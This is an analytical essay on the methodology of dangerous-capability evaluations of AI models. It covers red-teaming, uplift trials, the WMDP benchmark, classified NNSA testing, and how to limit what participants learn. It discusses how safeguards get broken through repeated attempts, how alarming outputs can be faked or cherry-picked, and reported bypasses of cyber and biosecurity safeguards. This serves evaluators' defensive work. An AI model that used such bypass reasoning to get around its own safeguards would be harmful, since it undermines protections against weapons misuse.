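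A tester can fake an alarming output by asking the model to repeat words from the prompt, then cropping the prompt out of the screenshot. Publishing only the most alarming outputs is harder to notice because the transcripts are real. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical weapons safeguards in one attempt at 1.4%. At that rate, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 94% chance of at least one success. If they publish only that success, readers can't tell whether the safeguards fail every time or once in 200 attempts.

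A single success can still matter, since a real attacker can also try 200 times. But a developer needs to know the number of attempts to judge how much time and skill an attack takes, and whether monitoring would detect the attacker before they succeed. The model's answer may also be wrong, and a red-teamer without training in chemistry can easily mistake a confident but useless answer for a dangerous one.

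Graders can exaggerate without realizing it. In 2013 Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. A grader who knows that a client hopes for a reassuring result, or a campaign group for an alarming one, may likewise lean toward that result on borderline answers.

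### How well the remedies work

Paying for accuracy can increase effort. In a study published in 2019, Uri Gneezy, John List and colleagues gave some high school students $25 just before a 25-question maths test and took back a dollar for each question they didn't get right. Because the students had no time to study, any gain had to come from trying harder. Scores rose among American students but not among students in Shanghai, who were probably already trying hard. This is good evidence that people can score below their ability when they aren't paid for accuracy, though $25 may not motivate experts with well-paid jobs.

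In an uplift trial, paying participants for accuracy also gives the control group a motive to use AI secretly, so it works best when participants are supervised in a room. It won't influence someone who expects to gain more from a false result, such as an employee with shares in the developer. For red-teamers, an organizer could pay by the hour and add a bonus only for findings that someone else can reproduce. OpenAI's biology bounty partly did this by paying for a single method that worked on ten fixed questions, which left less room for exaggerated descriptions.

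Blind grading has better evidence behind it, because clinical trials have directly compared blinded and unblinded assessors. AI researchers use it too. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI research proposals with published human work without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Blinded graders can still be impressed by neat writing, so graders of red-team findings should give separate scores for whether an answer would work and how well it reads.

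A second tester can check whether a finding holds up. In late October 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with one layer of safeguards switched off. The model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request. A tester who wanted attention could have published the first result alone, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also notes that every version with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

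Outside testers can't always check whether a developer has fixed the flaws they find. AISI found a general method for bypassing GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

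Two honest testers can also get different results. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's own software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A second tester should therefore repeat the original setup exactly before changing anything. Otherwise, a red-teamer whose finding fails to replicate can plausibly blame the difference in software.

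Full logs make a red-teamer's results easier to replicate and show whether the red-teamer reported only selected attempts. They should include every attempt, with the complete prompt, the model version, the settings and the time. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can compare the red-teamer's log with its own, which would expose cropped prompts and omitted failures. The developer would then also have a complete record of the test, so logging suits red-teaming better than tests whose items must be kept from the developer. No one appears to have compared exaggeration rates with and without full logs, and a red-teamer could still practise on another account and log only later attempts.

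## Participants who remember hazardous answers

In May 1964 a US nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb using only public sources. The laboratory ran this Nth Country Experiment, named after whichever country might next want a bomb, to find out whether that country's scientists would need secret information. A third physicist joined in 1965. Frank reported in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) that the team spent about three person-years on the work over two and a half years.

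The laboratory's own weapon designers calculated how the device would perform without anyone building it, and the physicists received the results as if a real test had taken place. Dobson, Selden and Frank state in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (1969) that the experiment was successful.

The physicists needed a security clearance and worked inside the laboratory's fence, but all technical questions and answers had to be in writing, because a colleague's surprised expression might have revealed something. The physicists also recorded every possible leak they noticed. Once, a secretary hurried around collecting seminar notices that had gone out too early, and the team inferred that the seminar's subject was important.

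The physicists also had to classify their own notebooks and anything they deduced from public books, because the US Atomic Energy Act makes most information about nuclear weapons "Restricted Data", whoever produces it. Their briefing was legally secret for the same reason. The 1969 report went out in 109 numbered copies, and most of the technical pages are still missing from the public version.

These rules could control the notebooks but not what the physicists remembered. Selden joined the laboratory's weapon designers, so his knowledge stayed within the laboratory, but Dobson left for a teaching job. The law could punish him for sharing the design but could not make him forget it. An AI company that runs a biology trial has even less control, because biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls,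 so a private trial usually depends on confidentiality agreements.

### Why a successful test teaches the most

Replacing a leaked question doesn't make participants forget the hazardous answers they have read, and they learn most when the model performs well. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, developed detailed plans despite the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The finding is a useful warning, but the investigators presumably had to read the plans to reach it.

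OpenAI had this problem in mind when it limited its 2024 trial to 100 people. It expected that it would repeat the trial and that other developers would run their own, each time exposing a new group to hazardous answers. But small trials can miss real effects, so Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend recruiting enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, such as a fivefold improvement.

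Suppose 5% of people can do a hazardous task without AI and 25% can do it with AI. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, a trial needs about 39 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and about 12 of those 78 people will leave having done the task. A 95% chance requires about 67 people in each arm, and about 20 of those 134 will leave having done it. If the AI gives no help, about seven of the 134 will.

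### Proxy tasks and their limits

The surest protection is to use only harmless proxy tasks, as the Active Site trial and the Los Alamos pilot did. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their criteria for choosing a task. It should involve no hazardous materials, and no likely mistake should create any. The task should also resemble what an attacker would do and be hard enough that few people succeed without AI. They expect that finding a task both realistic and hard enough would take an immense number of trial runs.

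The law is another reason to use proxies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study AI assistance with real weapons risk accidentally breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so they often test similar but harmless procedures, such as making medicines or growing low-risk bacteria.

Researchers learn less about the dangerous task from a safer proxy. Harmless procedures have many public tutorials, so the control arm may do well without AI and the measured uplift may be too small. A model may also have learned from those tutorials and give much better advice on the harmless procedure than on a rare, dangerous one, which would make the uplift look too large. Keeping a study on computers also makes it safer but less informative. Scale AI points out that participants in its novice study would still have to turn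 their knowledge into real-world action. The results can't show whether they would succeed.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking proxies against other safe tasks by measuring how similar the tasks are and how well results on one predict results on another. A proxy would need an R² above 0.25 before anyone applied it to a dangerous task, meaning that it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. This is a low bar, because at an R² of 0.25 the typical prediction error is still √(1 − 0.25), or 87%, of what it would be without the proxy. The method also leaves unchecked whether the proxy predicts results on the dangerous task, because checking that would mean running the dangerous task.

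### Filtering the WMDP questions

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used the proxy idea for written questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of something hazardous. The team filtered them in three steps:

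1. Specialists flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team removed those immediately.
2. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, since most of the concerns were about those subjects.
3. The team assessed the set against US export controls with the help of outside lawyers.

Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions private and used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy. Two open models had similar accuracy on the private and public biology questions. Their accuracy on both sets also fell by similar amounts after "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. The public questions therefore seem to be a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones, although with only 122 private questions the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

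However, both sets consist of multiple-choice questions from the same project. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into the steps needed for a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which still uses the chemistry questions, gives the same warning about multistep tasks. Filtering also protects only the public, since the experts who removed the 122 questions had to read them first.

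### Splitting a dangerous sequence

If a test has to include dangerous steps, the organizer can make sure nobody learns a complete sequence. OpenAI's five tasks covered five stages of creating a biological threat, but each involved a different process and biological agent. A participant who got all five right would still not know how to make any particular weapon.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks, about 15 people worked through six consecutive parts of a single virology problem. This is a better test of whether someone can complete a whole plan, but it also exposes each participant to the full sequence.

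Splitting a sequence of steps among participants can hide how many people could complete all of it. Suppose the sequence has five steps, the organizer gives each step to different people, and 60% succeed at each. If the same people would succeed at every step, 60% could complete the whole sequence. If success at one step is unrelated to success at the others, only 0.6^5, or about 8%, could. The organizer can't tell these cases apart, and won't see a mistake at one step ruin the next.

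Graders can also work on fragments, each marking the same part of many answers. This is difficult when later steps depend on earlier ones. Under OpenAI's scoring rules, participants who missed a preliminary step got no points for more advanced steps, so a grader who saw only a later step would have to know whether the earlier one was right. OpenAI instead gave complete answers to a virologist with more than ten years' experience in assessing such threats, and a second expert confirmed the scores. To protect their study's integrity, Zhang and colleagues withheld most of the answer keys from the staff who collected their data, which also left those staff with less to remember.

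In red-teaming, the organizer can withhold the model's output from the red-teamers. Software could send each answer to a cleared grader and show the red-teamer only whether the attempt worked. The red-teamer would learn a way past the safeguards but not the hazardous answer. However, they would find it harder to improve the next attempt, so the safeguards might look stronger than they are. This wouldn't work in an uplift trial, because participants have to read the model's advice to use it.

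### Supervised rooms and expert participants

A supervised room can stop people from photographing or copying an answer, but not from remembering it. OpenAI gave only its vetted experts a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and they could use it only on site during the experiment. The students had the ordinary version and spent considerable time trying to get around its safeguards. Refusals or technical errors appeared in 30 student conversations and three expert ones by one automated count, and in 28 student conversations and 17 expert ones by another.

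OpenAI also switched off GPT-4's tools, such as web browsing, which probably made the measured uplift smaller than the uplift an attacker could get. The time limit mattered less, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish.

Experts may have less to learn from a hazardous answer than novices, but they can do more with new information. In OpenAI's trial, experts had a larger measured gain from GPT-4 than novices did, so they may have learned something too, although the gain was not statistically significant and the experts used a less restricted model. A trial of experts also can't show how much a model would help a novice, which is often what the evaluator most wants to know.

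### Classified testing

Governments can test with people who already know the secrets and have a legal duty to protect them. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that a presidential memorandum in October 2024 called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, was already testing Anthropic's Claude models.

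In August 2025 Anthropic described how the two sides had worked together without revealing their secrets to each other:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment.
2. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, software that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.
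4. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA examples and shared the classifier's results. The NNSA could then check them without seeing users' conversations.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning, whereas few real conversations are about nuclear subjects. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a false alarm rate of almost 4% could wrongly flag none of them. In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a further review step cleared. It also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

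This arrangement is probably the safest way to test for nuclear weapons knowledge, because the NNSA's testers had little to learn from Claude and Anthropic's staff saw only what the NNSA chose to share. It would be harder to copy in biology, where much of the expertise is in universities and companies.

### Do participants learn anything new?

Organizers can argue that participants learn little in a few supervised hours that a determined person couldn't find in public sources. OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was easier to get online than it had expected, and it considers a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise more likely to hold an attacker back. Participants also forget details of what they saw.

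A selected and corrected answer is more useful than scattered facts. The Nth Country Experiment supports this, since the physicists started with public literature and finished with a successful design. Afterwards the laboratory asked them what information they would now tell spies to steal. The public version of the report omits their answer, but they could hardly have given a useful one before they knew which gaps mattered.

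Remembering which of the publicly suggested options are right can greatly narrow a search. Suppose a procedure involves ten choices, and public sources suggest three plausible options for each, giving 3^10, or 59,049, possible combinations. Someone who remembers the right option for seven of the choices has only 27 combinations left. A specialist could rule out many of the 59,049 from the start, so the memory would save a specialist less work than it would save a novice.

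Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to AI raised the share of responses showing a major error correction by 37 percentage points, although the margin of error runs from about 6 to 67 points. They suggest that error correction may explain more of the improvement than AI's help with finding information.

The argument about public sources is therefore most convincing for people who answer a few multiple-choice questions or search the web in a control arm. It is much weaker for someone who spends 13 hours on one problem with a capable model, or for a grader with the answer key.

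### Ethics review and debriefing

Ethics boards reviewed both OpenAI's trial and the Los Alamos pilot, and participants gave informed consent. But these boards mainly protect participants. Under US federal rules, the risks they consider exclude the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so approval doesn't mean that anyone has weighed the danger to the public. An organizer needs a separate review of that danger by people who understand it. Active Site, for example, had an advisory board.

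This review is most useful before the trial, when the organizer can still change a task that would teach participants too much. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep a secure register of planned uplift trials. Independent reviewers would check the methods before data collection, and auditors could read the plan without making it public.

Debriefing usually means explaining a study's purpose to participants afterwards and correcting any false beliefs it gave them. In a hazardous trial, correcting participants' mistakes would finish teaching them the hazardous material, so the organizer should withhold the right answers and individual scores. A debriefing can still cover what participants may not discuss and whom to contact if someone asks about the tasks. Staff should also collect all notes. In training before its trial, OpenAI told participants not to save, post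 or discuss the material, and warned that even information from public sources could help an attacker.

The Livermore laboratory was much more open with its physicists. According to Dobson and colleagues, it ended the experiment in September 1968 with open discussions, a summary of current US weapons technology and a visit to the Nevada Test Site. Dobson took part in most of this before he left to teach. He had a clearance and the laboratory presumably trusted him, but an AI company has no good reason to tell paid volunteers what they got wrong.

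### What evaluators publish and withhold

Before publication, reviewers can look for details that would help an attacker. The best-known case outside AI involved two studies of how bird flu might spread between mammals. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended leaving out key details, but in March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions. The experiments were already finished, so the review could affect only what people other than the researchers learned.

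Zhang and colleagues published their findings even though doing so might draw attention to how much AI can help a novice. They argue that withholding the findings would make it harder to prepare safeguards, and they left out operational details. That balance seems sensible, since nobody can learn a procedure from a table of average scores.

Evaluators differ in how much they disclose, and government testers are often the most secretive. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency has a key role in a new voluntary US testing programme, but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies are taking part.

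| Work | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | The laboratory task, materials and results | Little of importance, because the task was harmless |
| Anthropic and the NNSA, 2025 | How they built the classifier and how it performed | The list of warning signs and what the red-teaming found |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | The study's design and scores | Questions from the private tests and operational details |
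| US testing programme, 2026 | The National Security Agency's role | Which companies take part |

Proxy tasks such as the Los Alamos one have a weaker link to real attacks, but other laboratories can repeat them to check the results, which partly makes up for it. Nobody outside the NNSA and Anthropic can do that with their year of secret red-teaming.

Some reports also leave out information that would be safe to publish because it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize developers' red-teaming summaries for giving few details about methods and rarely comparing the model's help with what people could do using ordinary web search. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to make clear which effects an uplift trial had enough statistical power to detect.

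Secrecy became a political dispute in 2026. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes talks between the government and AI companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as ad hoc. The White House also wants a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AISI tests them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This could leave AISI less time before a release, and few other outside bodies have both the skills and the clearances to check a hazardous result.

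The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against relying entirely on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence. Evaluators could provide some of that evidence by publishing the number of participants, success rates, margins of error and rules for the control arm, and by letting a second cleared team repeat the hazardous part. That team would have to learn the same dangerous material, so it should consist of people who already know most of it.
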